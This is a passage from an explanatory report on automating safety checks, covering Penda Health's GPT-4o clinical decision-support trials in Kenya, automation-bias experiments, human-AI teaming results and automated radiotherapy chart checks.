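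Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers treat most patients. These clinicians have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they must deal with almost any illness. Penda's first decision-support software was rule-based. After Penda introduced it alongside other improvements, adherence to treatment guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the software covered only some common conditions, and clinicians still made many errors in taking histories and diagnosis.

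In January 2025, Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during the visit. When the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the tool shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician can reject the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The table gives the results from March and April 2025, after staff had a month to get used to the tool.

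| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These figures imply that the tool reduced the share of visits with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%, so most of the errors remained. Even when its final signal on treatment was green, indicating approval, the doctors found an error in 33.6% of visits.

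However, the doctors often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error scored only 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the errors may therefore have been differences of opinion.

The doctors also saw only the notes, so a clinician who asked the same questions but recorded more of the answers would seem better at taking histories. By the end of the study, the median note length was 600 characters for clinicians with the tool and 490 for those without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis.

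The study did not show that patients got healthier. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. About 60% of patients did not answer. Patients' behaviour was a misleading guide to the quality of care, because those given inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%).

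The benefit depended heavily on managers getting clinicians to act on the warnings. During the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then coached its staff and showed clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved warning dropped from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at 40% in the other group, where the software recorded warnings without showing them. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the other group.

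### The randomised trial that followed

A trial designed to measure patients' health began in the same network four days after that study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and having a missed diagnosis.

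Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without the tool (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval of 0.55 to 1.08. Neither difference was statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the tool, while the adjusted odds of failure were lower with it, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other.

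The trial doesn't prove that the tool has no effect. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. They estimated that the plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. They also offered clinicians no extra incentives to use the tool, and some clinicians working without it may have learned from it during the earlier study.

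As in the earlier study, the tool improved the notes. Reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when a clinician had used the tool. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, so this finding is more independent than the earlier one.

A trial like this would barely detect some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She later said AI Consult had helped her catch a possible heart defect she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such a case could matter more than dozens of improved notes, but one child would hardly change the failure rate among thousands of patients, and an undetected defect might cause no obvious problem within 14 days.

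### When the safety net gives bad advice

A checker can also introduce errors. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. Doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 other records, the tool's advice led clinicians to completely eliminate a risk present in their first notes.

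*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) also reports that 46.2% of the harmful recommendations concerned inappropriate drugs, and 31.6% left out a critical possible diagnosis. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The comparison of 118 with 67 slightly favours the tool, but it gives every risk equal weight.

Penda's own staff had audited 100 random cases from the same version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none in 99 cases would be 0.922^99, or about 1 in 3,000, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The auditors probably used a more lenient standard than the outside doctors, or the advice changed between the two reviews.

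In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the newer version gave with red warnings, and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. This rate is lower than in 2024, but it covers only advice given with red warnings, so it doesn't show that the tool became safer. The trial was also too small to rule out rare serious harm.

Good advice can also fail to reach the clinician. During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after visiting a Penda clinic. The model had produced several red warnings, including a recommendation to give oxygen. The software was not displaying red warnings reliably then, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

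### What the machines replaced

These systems differ in how much human checking they removed.

| System | What the machine took over | What people still did | Did it replace a second person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing checklist | Keeping the crew's place and confirming many switch positions | Opened the checklist, set the controls and confirmed items without sensors | No, both pilots remained |
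| Barcode scanner | Comparing codes with the order | Prepared the drug, scanned it and judged whether the order made sense | Only if the hospital drops the second nurse's check |
| MASAI | Choosing which mammograms needed two readers, and helping radiologists examine them | Read every image | Yes, for about 90% of examinations |
| AI Consult | Reviewing the notes during the visit | Examined the patient and made every decision | No, it added a check |

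MASAI is therefore the only one of these studies with strong evidence for removing a human check. It does not support removing the remaining radiologist, because the researchers never tested the AI alone. The Kenyan studies give even less support for removing a person, since AI Consult added a check for clinicians who mostly had none. A tool that reduces treatment errors by 13% might be well worth having there and still be much worse than a second clinician.

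MASAI also had unusually good conditions for a trial. Radiologists read large numbers of similar images, and missed cancers often become apparent within two years. The trial still needed more than 100,000 women to observe about 175 interval cancers. Researchers would need 17.5 million procedures to observe as many cases of an accident that happens once in 100,000 procedures. The AI could also be poor at detecting a rare type of tumour without this showing in the overall result. If a type occurred in 1 woman in 100,000, the AI group would be more likely than not to contain no cases of it.

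The 777's checklist has an advantage with rare errors because a sensor tests a switch's position in the same way whether crews set it wrongly every day or once in a million flights. An engineer can test this without waiting for a real error, by moving the switch to the wrong position and seeing whether the checklist line stays unlit. But the checklist covers only conditions that the designers listed and the sensors can detect. A learned model can respond to problems that nobody listed, but good results on common cases don't show how it will handle rare ones.

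Clinic visits vary much more than mammograms or switch positions. A frightened patient may describe the problem badly or mention the most important symptom last. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* warns that the dangerous error in such cases is a plausible, confident answer that ends the search before anyone has ruled out something serious. AI Consult can reduce this risk by suggesting another question, but it has only the information the clinician types. In 3 of the 12 safety reports that Korom and colleagues reviewed, the tool could not have changed the outcome, because the clinician had not entered the necessary details or the patient had left before treatment was complete.

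## Do people still catch errors when a machine does most of the work?

Most organisations that let a machine take over a check still rely on people to catch the machine's errors. MASAI kept one radiologist for most mammograms, and the Boeing 777 still has two pilots alongside its electronic checklist. This protection is weaker than it seems if people stop checking for themselves because the machine is usually right, and experiments since the early 1990s suggest that they often do. Even so, people with a machine's help can still make fewer errors overall than people without it.

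### Three checklists and a fire warning

Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones in a NASA flight simulator. Twelve two-pilot crews from a major airline took part, four with each checklist. Both electronic versions could sense the state of many items, but they left the pilots with different amounts to do:

- **Manually acknowledged:** the pilot touched each item on the screen. The computer then checked it and turned it amber if it was incomplete.
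- **Automatically ticked:** when the pilot opened the checklist, the computer immediately marked the completed items in green. It could sense about 70% of items, so the pilot dealt only with the rest and any that were incomplete.

The important test came on the last of four flights, just after the simulated aircraft took off from San Francisco. A fire warning came on for nine seconds and went out, with no other sign of fire. Both engines lost power, the right one far more than the left. The crews had to work out what was wrong and return to the airport. All 12 landed safely, but six first shut down an engine, which the researchers counted as an error because the aircraft had only two and the left one was working better.

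| Checklist | Crews that shut down an engine |
|---|---|
| Paper | 1 of 4 |
| Manually acknowledged | 2 of 4 |
| Automatically ticked | 3 of 4 (one restarted it immediately) |

In *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), crews discussed less information about the state of the aircraft as the checklist became more automatic. Crews that kept both engines running discussed more of it than the others. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded that a checklist discourages crews from gathering information if it encourages them to rely on its display instead of the system itself. They had the same concern about crews who carry out steps from memory. A green line on the checklist can confirm that an engine is off, but not that the crew shut down the right one.

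There were too few crews to show that automation caused the errors. If the checklists had made no difference and the same six crews would have shut down an engine anyway, chance alone would have put at most one of them in the paper group about 27% of the time.

Other measures favoured the electronic checklists. An experienced pilot who observed every flight from the cockpit gave the crews with automatic ticking the highest average rating for flight performance, 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.7 for the paper crews and 3.6 for the others. Five of the six crews that landed fastest after the bird strike had electronic checklists, and a quick return was a reasonable response to the emergency. But two raters who later watched the videotapes found no consistent difference between the groups.

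The touchscreens may also have helped pilots follow each other's work. When the flying pilot looked at the other pilot's display, the other pilot was touching it 72% of the time with automatic ticking, 60% with manual acknowledgement, and 12.5% with paper. Electronic checklists may therefore make a colleague's actions easier to see but give both pilots less reason to examine the engines.

### Missed problems and wrong advice

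Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of looking for oneself, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A doctor who relies on allergy software might miss an allergy that produced no alert, or withhold a safe drug because of a false alert.

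Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that measured both forms. She published the work with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. The students kept a moving target centred on a screen while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events needed their attention, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

Half of the students had a computer aid that told them when to respond and what to do. It failed to flag six events and gave the wrong instruction on six others. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

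| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid didn't flag | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Total correct, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students did better overall with the aid, but they were much worse at noticing the events it failed to flag. They gave about 11 more correct responses when its prompts were right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it flagged nothing or gave a wrong instruction. The advantage would disappear if errors on those 12 events were about 1.8 times as serious as errors on the others. This could easily happen in a hospital if the software handled routine prescriptions well but failed on the unusual ones that were most dangerous.

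The result also depends on how often the aid fails. If the students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20 of the 100 events. But the students might have noticed the failures and relied on it less.

People can leave work to a machine even when they know it is unreliable. Students who felt the aid had taken some responsibility off them made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. Too much faith in the aid's accuracy doesn't explain the errors, because students thought on average that it flagged about 81% of events, when it flagged 94%.

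The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task with no real consequences, so the size of the effect may not apply to professionals. Skitka mentions a related simulator study with two-pilot crews, in which automation bias was still a problem. That study had no pilots working alone, so it couldn't show whether a second pilot reduced the bias.

### Why training and reminders help so little

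A second experiment with 144 students tested three remedies for automation bias. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. The training also had three versions. Some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others that they must. The rest learned that they must and that people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids.

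None of these measures significantly reduced omissions. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the 6 unflagged events. The training that explained both types of error reduced commissions to 2.59 out of 6, compared with 3.31 for students told they must check and 3.84 for those told they could. Even the best-trained group followed about 43% of the wrong instructions. The "Verify" reminder and the second person made no significant difference to commissions.

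The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the setup may have been closer to a busy ward than to an ideal double check. Both people could rely on the same aid, which may have made them likely to miss the same events. A second person who had no other task and could not see the aid might have caught more.

The training probably helped only with errors of commission because a wrong instruction gives people something to check. When the aid gives no alert, they have to keep watching the gauges without knowing whether anything is wrong, while other tasks compete for their attention.

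In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain why people miss machine errors mainly in terms of attention. People with several things to do shift their attention towards the tasks that the machine doesn't handle. Because a reliable machine rarely fails, this seldom causes them problems, and the habit grows stronger the longer nothing goes wrong. They found this behaviour in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it and that instructions don't reliably prevent it.

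In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people perform flight tasks while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The participants caught about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied over time, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. Consistent reliability seems to make people less watchful.

Paying less attention to a reliable machine can be reasonable. If a nurse has ten tasks and software handles one well, she may prevent more harm by concentrating on the other nine. The software would save her no time if she redid all its work. This argument is weaker when an organisation has given her the job of catching the software's errors, because the organisation's safety case then depends on attention she has sensibly moved to other tasks.

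### Reviewing language models' mistakes

Language models give people longer and more persuasive advice than the aids in these early experiments. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how such advice affects doctors. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan and with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

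The doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, with an interval of 7 to 21. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The doctors given errors did worse despite their training and the option to consult other sources.

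Both groups had access to AI, so the experiment doesn't show that doctors would have done better without it. The researchers also put errors in half of the recommendations given to one group, far more than a hospital would accept. But the result shows that review by a trained doctor is not enough to remove a model's errors.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, had more encouraging results. A language model and the clinician each assessed a case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the model's opinion before giving their own, 82% when they gave their own first, and 75% when they used only conventional resources. The model was usually right in this trial, so following it usually helped.

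AI can also help people find errors in another model's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. A model trained to criticise code caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did. People who used its criticisms wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer imaginary problems than the model did alone. OpenAI was testing its own product, and inserted bugs may be easier to find than natural ones. Still, the reviewers received criticisms to investigate, unlike the doctors in Pakistan, who received answers to accept or reject.

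### When the pair does worse than one of its members

Having a person review a machine's work can make the final result worse. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right. If a doctor corrects 4 of the 10 errors but overrules 9 of the 90 correct diagnoses, only 85 end up right.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They still did better than people without AI, so a study that didn't test the AI alone could make the combination look like a complete success.

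People working with an AI tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but when the AI was more accurate, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Experiments on creating content had more promising results, though there were fewer of them.

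These experiments mostly predate current language models, so their average is a poor guide to how today's systems will perform. In the later trial by Everett and colleagues, the model alone scored 90%, higher than both groups of clinicians who worked with it. This result fits the pattern but doesn't confirm it, because the difference was not statistically significant.

In the example with 100 diagnoses, the doctor might be worth having despite lowering average accuracy if the 4 corrected errors would have killed patients and the 9 new ones caused only extra tests. To find out, an organisation would need to count errors by severity. It should also record how often reviewers change correct answers, because counting only the errors they catch would leave out the 9 this doctor introduced.

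### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

A reviewer who relies on AI every day might also lose some of the skill needed to work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on colonoscopy video. After the introduction, doctors used the AI or worked without it depending on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

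The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. This difference of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so lack of basic training is an unlikely cause.

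The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or avoid it, and it had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. For example, the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the earlier one. Doctors who were tired or hurried from the extra work might find fewer adenomas even if their skill hadn't changed.

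The examinations with AI are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI arrived, even though randomised trials generally find that doctors detect more when using AI. Different patients or a heavier workload could explain why detection fell both with and without AI, while loss of skill would most naturally affect the examinations without it.

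The study still identifies a risk that ordinary trials can miss. If a trial compares doctors using AI with doctors working without it, the AI could appear beneficial even as both groups become less skilled. A stronger test would randomly assign some centres to introduce AI later and measure how well doctors at every centre perform without it. It should also follow the doctors for longer than three months, to see whether any loss of skill grows or disappears with practice.

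### Twice as much work to review

AI can produce more work than reviewers can check, even if they remain skilled and attentive. He and colleagues (2026) followed 802 software developers whose output doubled. A team in that position has to double its review hours, spend less time on each change, or leave some changes unreviewed.

The number of errors that get past review is

*n* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

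where *n* is the number of changes, *e* is the share containing an error, and *c* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a team makes 100 changes a month, 5% contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 60% of these. Two errors get through. If output doubles and nothing else changes, four get through.

| | Changes | Share with an error | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
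|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 5% | 60% | 2 |
| Output doubles, same quality of review | 200 | 5% | 60% | 4 |
| Output doubles, hurried review | 200 | 5% | 40% | 6 |
| Output doubles, AI halves the error rate | 200 | 2.5% | 60% | 2 |

If the error rate stayed the same, reviewers would have to catch 80% of errors to keep the number they miss at two, while reading twice as much code. At 30 minutes per change, reviewing the extra code would take another 50 hours a month.

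Twice as much useful software may justify more errors, since the risk per change is the same in the second row as in the first. That argument is stronger for a team adding minor features than for one changing a system that controls drug doses. Reviewers could also save time by reading simple changes quickly, but this is risky when language models fail at steps that people find easy. Having AI review the code too is more promising, but if the reviewing model has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the code, the remaining errors will be the ones it is worst at finding.

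### Ways to keep people looking

Some changes to the reviewer's task have worked better than general instructions to be careful. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had participants do an automated task manually for ten minutes midway through an experiment. Afterwards, the participants were better at detecting the automation's failures. Regular unaided work might therefore help doctors stay watchful as well as keep their skills, but the experiment did not test how long the benefit would last in a hospital.

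Seeing an automated aid fail also seems to work better than being warned that it can. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had some people encounter wrong diagnoses from an aid while they were learning to use it. These people later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

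Another approach is to have people answer before they see the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with a delay before the AI's advice appeared and a button that people had to press to see it. Overall, people followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the AI's reasons. But they rated the most effective designs worst, so staff under pressure may look for ways around them.

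Answering before seeing the machine's answer does not always improve results. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the order made no significant difference to the clinicians' scores. A person who answers first is less likely to copy the machine's error, but may also keep a wrong answer when the machine is right. Answering first is most useful where the machine's errors are dangerous and people can recognise them.

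Evidence from ordinary work supports giving people feedback on how they respond to the machine's advice. Penda's clinicians, for example, left fewer red warnings unresolved once managers coached them and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Such feedback encourages people to respond to warnings, but it can't teach them to notice a problem that the software never flags. Managers could test whether clinicians notice such problems by occasionally planting an error and withholding the warning, provided that someone removes the error before it can reach a patient.

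## How should checking be divided when a task is only partly automatable?

Software can often do some steps of a check but not others, so an organisation has to decide how to divide the steps between software and people. Automation bias makes it risky to have software do every step while a person monitors it. Radiotherapy is a useful example because medical physicists have broken one of their checks into well over a hundred items and argued in print about which ones software should do.

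### The physicist's check

Radiotherapy treats cancer with radiation, usually in a series of small doses called fractions. A doctor outlines the tumour on a CT scan and prescribes a dose. A planner works out which beams will deliver that dose while sparing nearby organs, and the doctor reviews the plan. Before the first fraction, a medical physicist checks the plan and the rest of the patient's chart.

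*Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM), lists what this check should cover. Many items are comparisons, such as whether the dose in the plan matches the prescription. Others require judgement, such as whether the dose is reasonably distributed. A few concern the patient's history. For example, if the patient has had radiotherapy before, the physicist should add the earlier dose to the new one.

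A study of 4,407 incidents at two clinics found that this check and a weekly chart review were the most effective ways to detect serious incidents. But *Clinical physicists’ perceptions of weekly chart checks* reports that physicists' chart checks had a sensitivity of only 43% to 63% in published studies.

### How many items can software check?

The most detailed list of items to check comes from AAPM's *Strategies for Effective Physics Plan and Chart Review in Radiation Therapy* (2020), usually called TG-275 after the task group that wrote it. The group listed ways treatment can go wrong and scored the risk of each. It also surveyed physicists about what they check and estimated which checks software could do.

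Later papers give different counts of the items in the report. In a published debate, *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic* (Clouser, Chen and Rong, 2021), the physicist Edward Clouser counted 171, of which software could partly or fully check 109. *Toward automation of initial chart check for photon/electron EBRT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives 151. *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool* (Semeniuk and Wroe, 2026) gives 135, and *Development of a hybrid automated chart checking, data collection, and analysis system* (Clouser, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives "over 75".

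The lowest figure refers to a shorter table of high-risk items. The other papers don't explain their counts, but the differences probably depend on whether they count related checks as one item or several, and whether they include checks that apply only to some treatments.

The figure of 109 also combines two very different kinds of automation. Xu and colleagues use "full" to mean that software could do the whole check, and "partial" to mean that it could tell whether a piece of information is present but not whether it is correct. Software that finds a signed consent form in the chart has partly automated the consent check, even if the form is for a different treatment.

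How a clinic keeps its records also affects what software can check. Of the 151 items Xu and colleagues counted, TG-275 had rated 71 as not fully automatable. Three physicists who had built their own hospital's checking software changed 69 of those ratings. For example, TG-275 rated the check that a prescription follows clinical guidelines as impossible to automate. The hospital had already automated it, because its doctors wrote prescriptions in electronic templates and its guidelines were in a form that software could read. A clinic that scans handwritten prescriptions could not automate this check.

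Many of the new ratings were predictions, and developers may be too optimistic about what their own software could do. But there is good reason to want more automation, because a busy clinic is unlikely to complete the full TG-275 list by hand. Eight physicists at the hospital estimated how long that would take for a complex plan, and their estimates ranged from 37 minutes to about three hours.

### Clouser and Chen

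In the 2021 debate, Clouser argued for replacing manual chart checks with software, and Quan Chen, another physicist, argued against it.

Clouser argued mainly that software doesn't get tired. It checks an urgent plan the same way as any other, even if the plan arrives 45 minutes before the patient's treatment or late on a Friday after a day of demanding procedures. It can also check a plan while the planner is still working on it, so the planner can correct an error immediately and nobody has the awkward task of criticising a colleague's work.

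Chen answered that existing tools covered only a small part of what physicists do. One tool from 2016 automated 19 of the 33 items on its hospital's list. The software couldn't read the free text that made up much of a chart, or the records from other clinics that often arrived by fax. Clinics also keep changing their equipment and treatments, and someone has to update the software each time.

Chen also objects that even software that works exactly as intended can't catch an error that nobody foresaw, or one that someone made before the information reached the chart. Suppose a junior doctor knows that a patient has had radiotherapy before but forgets to tick the box that records it. The software will treat the patient as new to radiotherapy, but a physicist might have heard about the earlier treatment in a meeting or seen it in an email. In TG-275, miscommunication about an earlier dose,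 a pacemaker or a pregnancy had the second-highest risk score of any error in this kind of treatment.

In his rebuttal, Clouser agreed with nearly all of this and conceded that software could not replace people yet. He wanted full automation as a long-term goal, and thought that some resistance to it came from a general preference for the way things are. If physicists have information that the software lacks, he argued, clinics should add it to the software. He also argued that when an incident exposes a gap, a programmer can add a rule, which the software will keep applying even if people forget it.

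Chen agreed that software should do simple comparisons. But he thought the conversations that Clouser found awkward were useful, because physicists learn from them why a plan is unusual and how an error happened. He also worried that when a clinic introduced a treatment the software didn't cover, physicists would have to check those plans themselves, perhaps after years of relying on the software.

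Clouser's point about memory is strong for errors that have already happened. A clinic that adds a rule after an incident no longer needs every physicist to remember the incident. His answer about missing information is weaker, because a doctor who forgets to tick a box could just as easily forget to give the software the same information another way.

### A tool that divides the work

Clouser and Chen later worked on the same checking tool, Chartist, which Clouser's department at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona had been using since October 2020. It identifies which features a plan has, such as an implanted device or earlier radiotherapy, and shows the physicist only the checks that apply. Software does some of these checks, people do others, and some are shared.

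For shared items, the software can report a fault but can't mark the item as done. If it finds nothing wrong, a physicist still has to consider whatever it couldn't assess. This prevents a partial check from looking like a complete one. The software also checks some of the ticks people make. For example, if a physicist marks a document as uploaded, the software looks for the document.

Clouser, Chen and colleagues analysed 7,882 chart checks from October 2020 to the end of 2024.

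| Severity | Found by software | Found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 3,476 (49%) | 3,640 (51%) |
| Major | 242 (36%) | 437 (64%) |
| Bad enough to reject the plan | None, because it could mark errors only as minor or major | 71 |

These figures show who recorded each error, so they don't measure how many errors either checker missed. But they suggest people were still finding most of the serious errors.

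People recorded 38 major errors in 352 checks in the last quarter of 2020, but only 14 in 562 checks in the last quarter of 2024. Clouser, Chen and colleagues point out that they had automated some manual items and given planners software that corrected errors earlier. Another possible explanation is that physicists had started to look less carefully. Error counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but deliberately inserting errors and counting how many the physicists catch could.

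The tool also illustrates both of Chen's main concerns. When the clinic changed how it linked plans to prescriptions, the software produced a series of false alarms until someone altered it. The software selects items for the physicist's list using information that people entered earlier, so if nobody recorded a patient's previous radiotherapy, the list might not include the items that deal with it.

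### Errors in plans that physicists had passed

The tool that Semeniuk and Wroe tested checks some items automatically, such as the patient's name, the dose and the beam angles. It displays others for a person to judge, such as the instructions for positioning the patient. A person checks the rest manually, including the quality of the tumour outline, the treatment history and whether the plan reflects what the doctor intended.

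Some items are checked manually only because the tool can't access the data. Software could easily compare the positions of the metal leaves that shape the beam, since they are numbers, but a physicist has to check them because the database that the tool reads doesn't include them. A clinic should therefore ask whether an item is manual because it needs judgement or only because nobody has connected the right systems.

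The tool found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans that physicists had not yet checked, and in 37.1% of 159 plans that physicists had already passed. These were different plans, so the difference between the percentages doesn't show how many errors the physicists caught.

Most of the errors were minor. In one common error, staff scheduled two kinds of imaging when the doctor had prescribed only one. Semeniuk and Wroe report that physicists caught many severe errors, such as wrong doses, but missed more of those involving imaging, names, outlines and instructions for positioning the patient. A wrong positioning instruction could put the beam in the wrong place, so not every missed error was harmless.

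The percentage also depends heavily on what the tool looks for. When Semeniuk and Wroe added the imaging check in October 2024, the share of unchecked plans with an error rose from about 25% to 55%, though the plans themselves were probably no worse. The 37.1% figure measures how often plans broke any of the tool's rules, not how often patients were in danger. It still shows that physicists overlook many small discrepancies that software can find in about ten seconds.

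### When the wrong number goes in at the start

AI can now also draw the outlines and design the plan. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (2026), Court, Douglas and colleagues tested whether physicists would notice if someone had given such a system the wrong instructions. The study used a prototype of the Radiation Planning Assistant, which the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center is developing for clinics in poorer countries. The user enters the prescription and margins, and the system produces the outlines and the plan.

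A margin is a band of tissue around the target that also receives the full dose, in case the target moves or the patient isn't in exactly the right position. The clinic's standard margin for the prostate was 4 mm at the back and 6 mm on all other sides. The researchers made 20 prostate plans and deliberately put errors in five of them. Some of the five had a margin of only 3 mm on all sides, and some had a radiation dose of 66 gray instead of 60.

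Five physicists then reviewed the plans. They had the clinic's written standard but not the form where the user had entered the instructions, because the researchers assumed that busy reviewers often wouldn't look at it.

The physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never questioned a correct one. They found margins much harder to check. Two didn't comment on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged many of the 16 plans with correct margins.

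| Physicist | Wrong margins flagged, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged, out of 16 | Chance of catching all four by flagging as many plans at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 | 63% |
| B | 4 | 11 | 28% |
| C | 4 | 6 | 4% |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | – |

Physicist A flagged 18 of the 20 plans, so catching all four errors is weak evidence that A can recognise them. Only physicist C's result would be surprising if the flags had been random.

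A physicist can check a prescription by comparing two numbers, but checking a margin means measuring a few millimetres in three dimensions, or recreating the margin in other software that may draw it slightly differently. The plans also showed no sign of the error, because the system had designed each one to fit the wrong margin and each therefore met all its dose targets. Measured against the correct margin, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate target fell from 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57.

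Extra cues didn't help reviewers. In half of the plans, the name of the target area indicated whether the margin was standard, but reviewers seemed to pay little attention to it. Adding a 5 mm reference outline didn't help either.

The study included only five physicists, all from one institution, and the paper is inconsistent about the number of wrong prescriptions, giving three in the text but two in the table of plans. The text also reports that four of the five physicists caught the error in the first half and three caught those in the second half. If each half had one error, the physicists made 7 of 10 possible catches, or 70%. The reported 80% would fit three errors if the other two physicists each caught one of the two in the second half. Neither count changes the finding about margins.

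Court and colleagues rank possible solutions roughly by how well they expect them to work. They put default margins first, so that users rarely need to enter one, followed by a warning when someone changes the default. Checklists and automatic verification come next, and warnings in the user guide come last. They haven't tested this ranking, but it fits the general principle that preventing an error works better than asking someone to notice it.

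### Four questions for sorting steps

These cases suggest four questions to ask about each step of a check:

1. Can someone write down what counts as correct?
2. Is the information needed to judge it in the record?
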